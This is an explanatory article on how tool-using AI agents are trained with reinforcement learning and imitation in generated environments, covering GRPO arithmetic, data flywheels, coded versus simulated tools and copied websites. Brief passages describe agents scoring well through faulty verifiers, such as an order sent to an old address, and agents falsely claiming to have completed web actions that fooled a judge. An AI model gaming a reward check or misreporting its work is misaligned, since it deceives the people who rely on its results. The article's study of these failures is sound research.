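# Data flywheels and synthetic environments for training tool-using AI agents

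## How an agent is trained by trial and grading

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling software tools and reading the results before choosing what to do next. Companies train agents largely by trial and grading. The model attempts a task in a practice environment, an automatic check scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is reinforcement learning (RL), and its current wave began with o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and startups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and found that RL has since spread to office work such as updating customer records and building spreadsheets.

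According to *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), a paper on training search agents in fictional worlds, the bottleneck has moved from optimization to the supply of interactive environments where an agent's work can be checked. People cannot write enough of these by hand, so language models write the environments, tasks and checks, and some companies also retrain their agents on records of real use.

### One purchase, taken apart

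*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) describes an online shop in which an agent has to buy a red mug. The shop is a program with a database of products, carts, addresses and orders. Its Python functions, which search the products or create an order, are the agent's *tools*. The program and its database form the *environment*, the resettable software in which the agent acts.

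A *task* is an instruction together with a starting state and a verifier. Here the instruction is to buy a red mug, and the starting state is a database that contains such a mug, a customer account, and other records as distractions. The *verifier* is a short function that compares the database before and after the attempt and returns 1 if the purchase went through and 0 otherwise. Szot and colleagues add an *oracle solution*, a program that completes the purchase with the agent's tools to prove that the task is feasible. The oracle may look up the mug's identifier directly in the database, while the agent has to find it by searching.

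A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from instruction to final state. Here, the agent lists the available tools, reads the documentation of a few, searches for mugs, places an order and declares the task finished. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the shop, the task and the verifier for Apple's researchers. Such a model and the pipeline around it are called the *generator*.

The model being trained is also called the *policy*. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a policy as a function that takes the history of what the agent has seen and done and assigns a probability to each possible next action. The policy needs the whole history because the agent sees only what its tools return, never the full database. Training aims to raise the policy's average score.

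### Imitation and reinforcement

In each cycle, the policy attempts the task, the verifier scores the rollout, and the algorithm updates the policy by adjusting its weights. The updated policy then starts again from a reset environment. There are two main ways to turn scored attempts into an update.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate recorded successful attempts, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). It needs only one successful attempt per task. Szot and colleagues gave a strong model, GLM-5.2, up to four tries at each task, kept the first try that the verifier accepted, and dropped the task if all four failed. They then trained smaller models on the recordings. The smaller models were trained to imitate only the reasoning and the actions, which made up 721 million of the 5.9 billion tokens, because the agent doesn't need to learn to write the shop's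 replies. Szot and colleagues didn't use RL because they would have had to run it separately for every data mixture they compared, across 849 trained models, which they judged prohibitively expensive.

RL trains a model on its own attempts, and it needs several attempts at the same task that differ in score. According to Barber and Denain, SFT is more practical when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable verifier is hard to get, or when the attempts vary too little. One founder told them that labs behind the frontier lean towards SFT because a large RL pipeline is hard to build.

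RL is worth the trouble because imitation limits a model to the level of its examples. DeepSeek-AI (2025) argued this in *DeepSeek-R1*, adding that human-written reasoning is hard to supply at scale. The company trained one model, R1-Zero, by RL alone, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its answers were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. The company trained the final R1 on a few thousand worked examples first, then with RL, then with more SFT, and then with a second round of RL.

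The case for starting with some imitation is stronger for tool use than for mathematics, because a model that cannot yet write a valid tool call gets no reward. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a study of agents that call chemistry tools, found that RL from an untuned model was slow to teach the calling format, and that a short SFT warm-up helped at least as much as RL on its own. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), the model received positive feedback only if it completed an entire multi-turn interaction. RL alone was unstable and brought limited gains, and SFT beforehand substantially improved both stability and performance. Zhang (2026), in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, treats SFT as a way to get the model ready for RL, to be stopped once the model writes well-formed calls and succeeds some of the time. Further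 imitation tends to narrow the variety of behaviour RL can build on.

Another drawback of SFT is forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that SFT damages a model's other abilities more than RL does, across several datasets, model families and sizes. This could be because RL pushes the model away from bad answers, which plain imitation cannot do, or because RL trains on *on-policy data*, meaning attempts by the same version of the model that is being updated. *RL's Razor* (2025) separated these explanations by comparing four training methods on science questions. Both on-policy methods moved the model less from its starting point for the same performance, even though one of them used no bad answers and amounted to SFT on the model's own correct attempts. The method that learned from bad answers in outside data did not have this advantage. So where the attempts come from seems to matter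 more here than whether the method is called SFT or RL.

### How GRPO weighs an attempt

A raw score of 1 or 0 does not tell the algorithm how good an attempt was *for this task*. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected score and compares each attempt with the prediction. That network is often as large as the policy and costs memory and computation. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, does without it. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the average score of the group takes the place of the prediction. The *advantage* of attempt *i* is

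$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward that the verifier gives to attempt *i*, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards across all *G* attempts in the group.

Suppose the agent tries to buy the red mug eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each success and 0.0625 for each failure. The average over all eight attempts is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875, or about 0.433. A success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and a failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero because each is measured from the mean.

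The same arithmetic for other outcomes of eight attempts gives this:

| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none occurred |

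In the first and last rows, every reward equals the mean, so the formula as written would divide zero by zero. In practice, implementers add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero for all eight attempts. Comparing the eight attempts then gives the policy nothing to learn from, so the generator has to produce tasks that the current policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

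The figure 0.433 comes from dividing by *G*, as in Li and colleagues' formula. Software that divides by *G* − 1 instead gets 0.463, which gives a success a weight of +1.62. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the update rule, lists the choice of divisor, group size and the variety of rewards among the factors that affect the estimate.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation at all. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division favours tasks on which the scores hardly vary. In the table, a lone success in eight attempts weighs 2.65 times as much as a success in an evenly split group. Without the division, the two would weigh 0.875 and 0.5, a ratio of only 1.75. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. According to the textbook, this puts less weight on hard tasks with only a few correct attempts, which may be the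 tasks an agent can learn most from.

The update then makes every token the agent wrote in a positive-advantage attempt more likely, and every token it wrote in a negative-advantage attempt less likely. To limit the change, the algorithm stops rewarding a shift once a token's probability has moved past a set ratio, and it applies a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model. Because each rollout gets one score, all its tokens share one advantage. If the agent searched for teapots three times before it found the mug, the update reinforces the teapot searches too, and only comparison over many groups can separate the useful steps from the unhelpful ones.

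### Why recorded work and benchmarks run out

RL uses up tasks quickly. Each training step of R1-Zero took 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the full run of 10,400 steps took more than five million attempts. DeepSeek-AI reports that the run made 1.6 passes through the data, which implies roughly 208,000 different questions.

Human records of tool use fall far short of this. The internet is full of text and code, but it holds few step-by-step accounts of someone working through software that include the person's reasoning, the clicks and the software's responses. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) calls such records extremely costly to collect. The ByteDance team was building an agent that operates computers through the screen, and first tried adding the reasoning to finished recordings. This failed because annotators could hardly reconstruct what they had been thinking,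 so the team had people speak their thoughts aloud while they worked.

Even a perfect recording shows only the path one person took, and collecting more recordings does not remove this limit. If that person ordered the right mug, the recording cannot show how the shop would have responded to an order for the wrong one, or how to cancel that order. A model trained only on clean paths therefore gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. An environment responds to whatever the agent does, including its mistakes.

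Benchmarks are environments, but according to Zhang they hold only a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, counted three environments in one well-known human-made set and five in another. Real services are no substitute, because many have no public API and RL would have to call them thousands of times, quickly and without failures.

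Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. Szot and colleagues generated 458,752 tasks, which would cost about $92 million to $918 million to buy at those prices. The comparison is crude, since some of the generated tasks reuse an instruction with a different database and a hand-built task is probably richer, but it shows why generating tasks is appealing. Wang and colleagues used a generator to make 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks.

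### The two data flywheels

A *data flywheel* is a loop in which an agent's attempts become training data for its next version. It comes in two forms, depending on where the attempts happen.

ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 uses a flywheel in practice environments. The newest model produces new attempts, and a validation function sorts them by quality. The good ones are added to the SFT data, and the rest go into continual pre-training, an earlier and broader stage where flawed examples do less harm. The team then retrains the model through pre-training, SFT and RL, running pre-training less often than the other two, and uses the result to generate the next batch of attempts. Since a better model produces a larger share of good attempts, the team expects each cycle to speed up the next. This holds only to the extent that the validation function sorts correctly, because its mistakes also enter the training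 data.

The other flywheel uses data from real use, such as the live customer support described in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025). During conversations, staff marked which suggested reply they preferred, why they adopted it, whether the retrieved knowledge was relevant and what was missing. Those marks went directly into the training data, and the time between model updates fell from months to weeks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the coding-software company Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version of its model as often as every five hours.

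They use live traffic because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training with real users avoids the errors that come from simulating people, but the same task can't be reset and repeated. A practice shop can present the same mug order for eight attempts, while a live customer normally places an order once, and the reward has to come from whatever that customer does next.

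### What the agent learns is what earns reward

In both flywheels, the policy moves towards whatever scores well, but the score is only a proxy for what somebody wanted. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong attempts. In the mug example, a verifier that checks only whether a new order contains a red mug would pass an agent that sends the mug to an old address. If the other seven attempts in the group fail, that attempt receives an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

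A flawless verifier would not remove the risk, because the generator also determines what the agent can practise. Szot and colleagues' instructions state the goal unambiguously and never require the agent to ask the user a question, so an agent trained in that shop gets no practice in asking, for example, which of two red mugs the customer meant. Wang and colleagues leave out logging in, reasonably, because a person usually handles it. Other omissions are unintentional. A researcher at one laboratory complained to Barber and Denain that many website copies are buggy and teach nothing useful.

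High scores on generated tasks are therefore weak evidence of skill elsewhere. A *held-out test*, which uses tasks, environments or tools that the developers kept out of training, gives better evidence, and the results so far are mixed. Szot and colleagues' agents, trained only in generated apps, did well on three outside benchmarks. But Zhang cites Endless Terminals, a project that generates command-line tasks. A model trained on those tasks improved strongly on them but barely improved on a human-made benchmark unless it had first gone through SFT.

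## Building environments from code, databases and simulated tools

When an agent calls a tool, the reply can come from a real service, from a language model that generates a plausible answer, or from generated code that reads and writes a database. Researchers disagree about which is most common. *CM2* (2026), a paper on training agents with checklists, calls simulation by a language model the dominant approach, while Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) write in *SynthTools* that the vast majority of generated environments run their tools as code. The choice affects how fast training runs, what it costs, and whether an order placed at one step still exists at the next.

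### A shop small enough to print

The shop that sells the red mug needs only three tables:

| Table | Columns | Rows at the start |
|---|---|---|
| products | id, name, colour, price, stock | 17, mug, red, $9, 5 |
| | | 18, mug, blue, $9, 0 |
| | | 23, teapot, red, $24, 2 |
| addresses | id, customer, street, current | 1, 1, 4 Mill Lane, no |
| | | 2, 1, 12 Harbour Road, yes |
| orders | id, customer, product, quantity, address, status | 300, 1, 23, 1, 1, delivered |

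Customer 1 has already logged in, and the agent acts for that customer with three tools. `search_products(text)` returns the matching products, `list_addresses()` returns the customer's addresses, and `create_order(product_id, quantity, address_id)` places an order. The first two tools only read. The third changes the database, and its code could look like this:

```
def create_order(db, product_id, quantity, address_id):
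    product = db.products[product_id]
    if product.stock < quantity:
        return {"error": "not enough stock"}
    product.stock -= quantity
    order = db.add_order(customer=1, product=product_id,
                         quantity=quantity, address=address_id,
                         status="placed")
    return {"order_id": order.id, "status": order.status}
```

Suppose the agent calls `create_order(17, 1, 2)`. The stock of product 17 falls from 5 to 4, and a new row in the orders table records order 301, one red mug for 12 Harbour Road. The agent sees only the order number and the word "placed". If it searches for mugs again, it finds four red ones, because the search reads the table the order just changed.

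Generated apps are much bigger than this. The 64 apps that Szot and colleagues generated have 10,472 tools in total, with a median of 144 tools and 55 data types per app.

### Real, simulated and coded replies

A real retailer's interface would return accurate replies, but eight attempts at the mug task would buy eight mugs. Castellani and colleagues list other obstacles: access keys, usage quotas, rate limits, and interfaces that change or disappear. In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also cite network delay, which they say destabilises RL.

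A tool simulated by a large language model has no side effects and needs no programming. In *PhGPO* (2026), a study of how agents plan long sequences of tool calls, the model receives the tool's name, its arguments, the task, the user's request and a shortened history of recent calls. It then writes a short reply in the format a real tool would use. However, no database keeps track of changes such as a fall in stock. If an agent orders a red mug when five are in stock, the simulator may well report five again once the order has dropped out of the shortened history.

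*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a simulator can reply differently to the same action even when it has the full history. This is a problem for GRPO, which compares the attempts in a group as if they had all faced the same environment. If, in one of eight attempts, the simulator reports that red mugs have sold out, that attempt fails through bad luck, but the update still penalizes the policy.

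Generated code runs quickly and returns the same result for the same call on the same data. Cai and colleagues timed RL with coded tools. The language model's attempts and weight updates together took about six times as long as the environment's part. Most of the environment's time was spent waiting for a simulated customer, which was also a language model. Running the tool functions took almost no time.

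Environments built from code are also easy to reset. Wang and colleagues gave each of 1,024 parallel attempts its own copy of the database and restored the original after each attempt. Starting so many environments delayed training, so a background process prepared the next batch while the model was updating.

| | Real service | Simulated by a model | Generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | True replies, but data and interfaces change | Replies can contradict each other | Same reply every time, bugs included |
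| Speed | Network delays and rate limits | A model call for every tool call | Almost instant |
| Cost | Access, quotas and upkeep | Little to build, but every call costs | Paid mostly once, at generation |
| Resetting | Often impossible | Start again with an empty history | Restore the original database |

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives generated code full marks on all five properties it compares, including consistency and reproducibility. That is fair for code that works, but a wrong function is reproducible too, so much depends on how the code is written and tested.

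### The Agent World Model pipeline

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to write environments through a pipeline they call Agent World Model. The pipeline works in roughly the order a software team would, starting with what users want to do, then moving to the database and then the tools.

To generate scenarios, the pipeline starts with the names of 100 popular websites, and GPT-5 proposes similar sites and apps. A classifier keeps those where people mainly create, look up, change and delete records. It accepts shops and clinics but rejects news sites, because a model can invent a believable stock level but not a useful encyclopedia or a working search engine. A second filter removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings of the descriptions, and a cap prevents common types, such as online shops, from dominating the set. This left 1,000 scenarios.

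GPT-5 writes ten tasks for each scenario, 10,000 in all. Each task must include all the details the agent needs and be possible to complete with tools alone, without clicking through pages. GPT-5 writes the tasks this early because the later steps use them as a specification.

**Database schema.** GPT-5 works out from the ten tasks which tables and columns the app needs. For example, a task about cancelling an order implies an orders table with a status column. The model writes the tables for SQLite, a database that fits in a single file, and leaves out any table that no task requires. SQLite can enforce rules between tables, such as requiring each order to refer to an existing product.

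**Sample data.** GPT-5 works out which records must already exist for each task and writes them. It is also prompted to include records that do not match a search, like the blue mug above, so that the agent has something to rule out. The average environment has 18.5 tables and 129 records.

**Tool interface.** GPT-5 writes a specification listing each tool's name, purpose, inputs and outputs before it writes the Python code. In pilot runs that skipped the specification, environments with more than 30 tools often had inconsistent interfaces. The finished program averages about 2,000 lines and offers 35 tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.

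For each task, GPT-5 writes a checking function similar to the mug task's verifier, but this one returns a report of what changed in the database instead of 1 or 0. During training, a language model reads the report and the transcript and decides whether the agent completed the task.

The pipeline runs each component after generating it. If the component fails, another model call condenses the error message into a short diagnosis, and GPT-5 tries again with the diagnosis added to its instructions, up to five times. More than 85% of components ran at the first attempt. To save money, the pipeline accepts a database in which up to 10% of the tables or of the inserted records fail. If a component still has too many errors after the last try, the pipeline keeps the best version.

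Wang and colleagues put the cost at $57.09 per 100 samples. The largest parts were the tool specifications ($23.74), the sample data ($13.75) and the environment code ($12.81). If a sample means one environment, all 1,000 environments cost about $570. If the checking code is priced per 100 tasks instead, the total is about $770. Both totals leave out the researchers' time, but they are within the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted for a single task.

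### What the repair loop misses

The repair loop finds code that fails to run. A finished environment has to start, answer a health check and list its tools to pass. The shop above would pass even though its `create_order` function wrongly accepts negative quantities. An order for −3 mugs gets through the stock check, because 5 is not less than −3, and raises the stock from 5 to 8.

Bugs like this are common. Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of their environments and 100 from EnvScaler, the pipeline of Song and colleagues. In each cell, the first figure comes from GPT-5.1 and the second from Claude Sonnet 4.5:

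| | Agent World Model | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with at least one bug | 74%, 83% | 88%, 83% |
| Bugs per environment | 4.13, 2.70 | 1.82, 2.21 |
| Tasks that bugs block | 14.0%, 11.5% | 57.1%, 46.8% |

Agent World Model has more bugs per environment than EnvScaler, but its programs are three times as long, and it has fewer bugs per thousand lines (roughly 1.4 to 2.1, against 2.7 to 3.3). In a manual check of Agent World Model's bugs, 44% came from unusual inputs that the code did not handle, like the order for −3 mugs, and another 14% came from operations that broke the database's own rules. An agent that orders one mug never triggers the unusual-input bugs, which helps explain why bugs block so few tasks even though so many environments have them.

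The gap in blocked tasks is harder to explain by length. Agent World Model writes the tasks first and then only the tables and tools they need, which probably helps. However, both sets of figures come from two language models reading code, in a comparison run by one of the two competitors. The language models' bug counts for Agent World Model's environments differ by more than a third.

A stronger generator produces more code that runs, but not necessarily more bug-free environments. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate for environment code rose from 87% to 99%. The share of environments with at least one bug also rose, from 83% to 89%, though the average number of bugs per environment fell. With Qwen3.5, an open model, every environment had at least one bug.

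How much a bug harms training depends on which attempts run into it. A task that is impossible for every attempt wastes computing time but teaches nothing false, since all the scores are equal. A bug on only one of several correct routes is worse, because training then steers the policy away from a route that should have worked. About 4% of Wang and colleagues' training attempts hit an environment error. That figure includes only detected errors, so it would exclude cases where a function silently stores the wrong number.

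### Training in a coded world and in a simulated one

To find out whether writing all this code was worth it, Wang and colleagues also trained agents on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 inventing the replies. This follows two earlier projects, Simia and DreamGym, that trained agents in worlds simulated by a language model. The agents were Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Three outside benchmarks tested them: BFCLv3 on calling functions correctly, τ²-bench on customer-service conversations, and MCP-Universe on real online services. The scores are percentages:

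| Benchmark | Model size | Untrained | Simulated world | Coded world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4B | 54.92 | 55.52 | 64.50 |
| | 8B | 53.83 | 52.53 | 65.94 |
| | 14B | 61.25 | 67.68 | 70.18 |
| τ²-bench | 4B | 15.83 | 13.67 | 22.57 |
| | 8B | 26.44 | 31.30 | 33.45 |
| | 14B | 36.69 | 31.39 | 39.03 |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.15 | 6.15 | 6.70 |
| | 8B | 6.70 | 6.15 | 11.17 |
| | 14B | 8.38 | 10.62 | 12.29 |

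Training in the coded world gave the best results in all nine comparisons. In four of them, training in the simulated world left the agent worse than no training. Some of the gaps are tiny, however. The MCP-Universe percentages are consistent with a test of 179 tasks, so the 4B agent's lead there is one task.

Wang and colleagues attribute the better performance of agents trained in coded environments to the consistency of those environments, but the scoring may matter as much. When they kept the coded environments but showed the judge only the transcript, without the database report, the agents did about as badly on average as those trained in the simulated environment. A good part of the database's benefit could therefore come from the information it provides to the verifier, and less from the information it provides to the agent.

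The size of the gain over an untrained model is also in doubt. When Xu and colleagues retested the published agents on four benchmarks, the 4B agent averaged slightly more than the untrained model (25.47 against 24.09), but the 8B agent averaged slightly less (28.65 against 29.23). The two teams' test set-ups clearly differ. On the single-turn part of BFCLv3, Xu and colleagues measured 84% for the untrained 8B model and 85% for EnvScaler's 8B agent, while Wang and colleagues measured under 60% and about 33%.

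A likely reason is that Wang and colleagues made every agent work through two general tools, one that lists the available tools and one that calls them. Their own agents had practised this format in training. An agent that hadn't could lose many points on the format alone, which would exaggerate the coded world's gain over the untrained model. This affects the comparison with the simulated world less if the agents trained there had practised the same format. Xu and colleagues did not test those agents.

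### The case for simulated tools

The best argument for simulation is that much of what an agent has to learn does not depend on whether the replies are true. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool. It hardly matters whether it rained in Seattle that day, as long as the agent picks the right tool, passes the right city and date, and gives an answer that matches the reply. The paper also cites ZeroSearch, which trained search agents on made-up search results. Its agents did about as well as agents trained with real search when the simulator had 7 billion parameters, and could do better when it had 14 billion.

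This fits tools that only read. The mug shop is harder to simulate, since each reply depends on what earlier calls changed.

Castellani and colleagues give the simulator a written record of the current state. Ordinary code first checks that a call names an existing tool and has the required arguments in the right format. A language model then checks the rest against the record, for example whether any seats remain on a flight, and writes either a reply or an error message. The record works somewhat like a database, but the model still has to read it correctly each time.

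The simulator was right in 94% of 200 replies that the researchers checked by hand, and in 98% of 498 replies whose correct answer was already in the record. On ACEBench, a benchmark with coded tools, its replies matched those of the code in 151 of 161 calls. Most mismatches occurred because the simulator and the code ran checks in a different order, such as verifying the login before or after the arguments.

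Small error rates still add up over a long task. If errors are independent and each reply is right 94% of the time, all the replies will be correct in only 54% of ten-call attempts. At 98% accuracy, the share is 82%. Real attempts may fare better, because many of the hand-checked calls were deliberately faulty.

The advantage of simulation is scale. Castellani and colleagues generated 85,447 tools and kept the 73,883 that passed an automatic check, spread over 6,800 environments in 100 fields. They argue that coded environments are mostly limited to creating, reading, updating and deleting records, while a simulator can handle richer tools. Their showcase example, a calculator for the Black–Scholes formula for pricing stock options, is an odd choice because a few lines of code compute the formula exactly, while a language model can get it wrong. A tool that summarises a contract would be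 a better example.

Castellani and colleagues continued training three small Qwen3 models on the resulting attempts, which were recorded from a larger model, and all three improved on all four tests. The largest has 4 billion parameters, and its score rose from 43% to 54% on the part of BFCL built on real interfaces. But the models learned by imitation, without RL, and the experiment did not include a coded world for comparison.

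SimSAT, which simulates long tasks, has the strongest result for simulation. Szot and colleagues report its scores on the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone and computer tasks. Imitation training on SimSAT's data raised a 4B model from 14.7% to 58.8% and a 9B model from 26.4% to 65.4%. Szot and colleagues' own coded apps raised the same models to 66.4% and 77.0%. Two older simulation projects, ToolACE and ToolAlpaca, mostly made the models worse. The quality and length of the simulated tasks therefore mattered far more than the switch from SimSAT to code. Part of the gain from code may also come from the amount of training, because Szot and colleagues trained on their full set of tasks four times and compared the result with SimSAT's published scores.

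Simulation can also require less compute. *CM2* mentions a model with only 1.5 billion parameters that specialises in imitating more than 20,000 tools. To assess whether such a model can replace a coded environment, *EnvSimBench* (2026) has simulators predict what a tool call will return and change. It takes the correct answers from EnvScaler's coded environments, since using one language model to mark another's simulation would be circular.

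### What a pipeline starts from

The other code-based pipelines differ from Agent World Model mainly in their raw material.

In EnvScaler, Song and colleagues start with two public collections of tool-use tasks and have a language model infer what kind of software each task would need. A task about rebooking a flight, for instance, might need an airline's booking system. The model then plans the software's data, rules and tools and writes them as a Python program.

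EnvScaler also tests how tools behave, which the Agent World Model repair loop mostly does not. One agent, which cannot see the code, sends test calls that include deliberate mistakes, such as deleting a file that does not exist. Another agent reads the code, the reply and the change in the data, and judges whether the tool behaved properly. After 100 rounds, the pipeline discards any environment that passed fewer than 85% of them. An environment that mishandled 15 calls out of 100 would still be kept, which makes the high bug counts above less surprising. EnvScaler produced 191 environments with about 19 tools each.

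AutoForge, by Cai and colleagues, builds environments from written descriptions of tools. A language model works out what data the tools must share and writes the code. The pipeline fills in the data values only when it generates a task, so that the data and task fit each other. It produced just 10 environments, each with more than 100 difficult tasks.

In EnvFactory, a search agent identifies which kinds of environment are still missing and finds documentation and usage examples for real services on the internet. A second agent writes the database and the tools. A third tests whether each tool returns the right result and changes the data correctly, then sends back a report locating any faults. Xu and colleagues built 85 environments with 842 tools this way.

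DeepSeek's pipeline for its V3.2 model starts from a task category, such as planning a trip. An agent with a command line and a search tool collects or generates data for that category, stores it in a database, and writes tools for it. The tasks come last and get gradually harder, and the agent adds tools when a task needs them. This is nearly the reverse of Agent World Model, where the tasks come first and determine the data. Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has published neither the pipeline nor the environments.

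| Pipeline | Starts from | Where the state lives | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 100 website names | SQLite database | 1,000 |
| EnvScaler | Existing tasks | Python object | 191 |
| AutoForge | Tool descriptions | List of named values | 10 |
| EnvFactory | Documentation of real services | Structured records | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Task categories and web data | Sandbox database | 1,827 |
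| SynthTools | A list of fields, such as finance | Text that the simulator reads | 6,800 |

Starting from website names leaves nearly everything to the model's idea of how such a site works. Existing tasks may resemble the benchmarks later used to test the agent, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is why EnvScaler's agents beat theirs on τ²-bench. This resemblance can't fully explain the gap, because EnvScaler's agents also did better when Xu and colleagues tested both on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of real services. EnvScaler's 8B agent passed 9.6% of the tasks there, compared with 6.2% for Wang and colleagues' 8B agent.

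The training recipe probably explains more of the ranking than the raw material does. EnvFactory's 8B agent had the best average in those tests, 33.40, followed by EnvScaler's at 32.72 and Agent World Model's at 28.65. But EnvFactory and EnvScaler used SFT before RL, while Agent World Model used RL alone. When Xu and colleagues dropped SFT from their recipe, their 8B agent scored 44.4% on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3 and 29.1% on τ²-bench, close to Agent World Model's 42.3% and 28.4%. Both agents did worse than the untrained model on τ²-bench.

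## Copying websites and desktop programs for training

The mug shop gives an agent three functions to call. Most real shops offer only web pages, so an agent has to search, click and fill in forms as a person would. Developers could have it practise on the real site, but they usually use a copy.

### Why the live web is hard to train on

Some agents train on real websites instead of copies, such as the browser agents in *OpenForgeRL* (2026), which used a remote browser service. But real sites change between attempts. If the task is to find the cheapest flat in a city, a new listing can change the right answer halfway through a group of eight attempts. Sending a message or booking a room also has real effects, and nobody can reset the site afterwards.

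It is also hard to tell whether an agent succeeded, because the site's database is hidden and a model has to judge the outcome from screenshots. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues write in *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research report, that when such a judge is wrong, it has typically believed an agent that confidently claimed to have done something that never went through.

Many sites also block automated visitors. Pandya and colleagues tested a model with 9 billion parameters on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on public websites. The model completed 66.5% of the tasks through a hosted browser service that avoids most blocks, and 50.9% without it. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), Chae, Park and Ritter had to drop 80 of the 300 tasks in Mind2Web-Online, another live benchmark, because of such problems. Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued Perplexity over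 its shopping tool, according to Barber and Denain. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Patel point to a commercial motive for blocking agents, since people whose agents shop for them don't see the ads.

Finally, much of the work people would like to hand over to agents, such as managing email, banking and health records, requires a login. Benchmarks can't provide real accounts, so tests on live sites mostly involve finding information that is open to any visitor.

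### Rebuilding a site from screenshots

Chae and colleagues built VeriEnv, a system that copies a website from screenshots. A coding agent running on GPT-5.2 writes the pages, the server code, a database, and scripts that start and reset the site. It then tests the site in a browser and fixes what doesn't work. Building a site and its tasks took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average.

The coding agent also writes a software development kit (SDK), a set of Python functions that read the site's hidden state. The agent in training can't use the SDK. In one task, it must find the first apartment in Columbus, Ohio, when the listings are sorted by price, and give its minimum monthly rent. A short program looks up the answer through the SDK, and the verifier checks whether the agent's reply contains it. In the mug shop, a similar function could confirm that order 301 went to the current address,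 even if the confirmation page showed only the order number.

The lookup shows that the task has an answer, but not that an agent can reach it by clicking. Four graduate students therefore checked a sample from the 149 sites and 7,400 tasks. The sites' functions worked about 90% of the time (search was the weakest, at 81%), and 90% of the tasks were possible, but the verifier was right on only 76% of them. The most common cause of its errors was that a reset had refilled the site with different random data, which left the stored answers out of date. Rerunning the lookup programs fixes this.

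Of 136 sites that Chae and colleagues analysed, 39 never worked, often because the coding agent had left out something basic such as a start-up script. Sites built around video or documents were also hard to copy faithfully.

The researchers trained two small models by SFT on successful attempts from 97 copied sites. They compared the results with training on Agent Data Protocol (ADP), a pool of older recordings. WebArena-Lite runs on five self-hosted sites, and Mind2Web-Online uses more than 100 live ones. The scores are percentages:

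| Model and benchmark | Untrained | ADP | Copied sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WebArena-Lite | 7.88 | 6.06 | 13.94 |
| Qwen3-4B, Mind2Web-Online | 13.18 | 11.36 | 20.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, WebArena-Lite | 3.03 | 9.09 | 12.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Mind2Web-Online | 11.36 | 24.09 | 24.55 |

The copies helped in all four cases, though the tests are small. The WebArena-Lite percentages fit a test of 165 tasks, which would make the gains ten and sixteen tasks. In the last row, the lead over ADP is one task. Chae and colleagues attribute ADP's good result there to overlap between its recordings and the test.

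The verifier's errors probably did less damage here than they would have in RL. An outdated answer mostly makes a verifier reject correct attempts. SFT on successful attempts only leaves those examples out of the training data, whereas RL would push the model away from them.

### Half the tasks were impossible

VeriEnv's coding agent debugged each site in a browser before any agent trained on it. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested generated sites that had not been debugged this way. Language models generated 500 websites of 15 to 30 pages each, including shops, banks and government services, with 6,842 tasks. A program then searched for a sequence of actions, up to a fixed length, that would complete each task, and found one for only 48.6% of the tasks.

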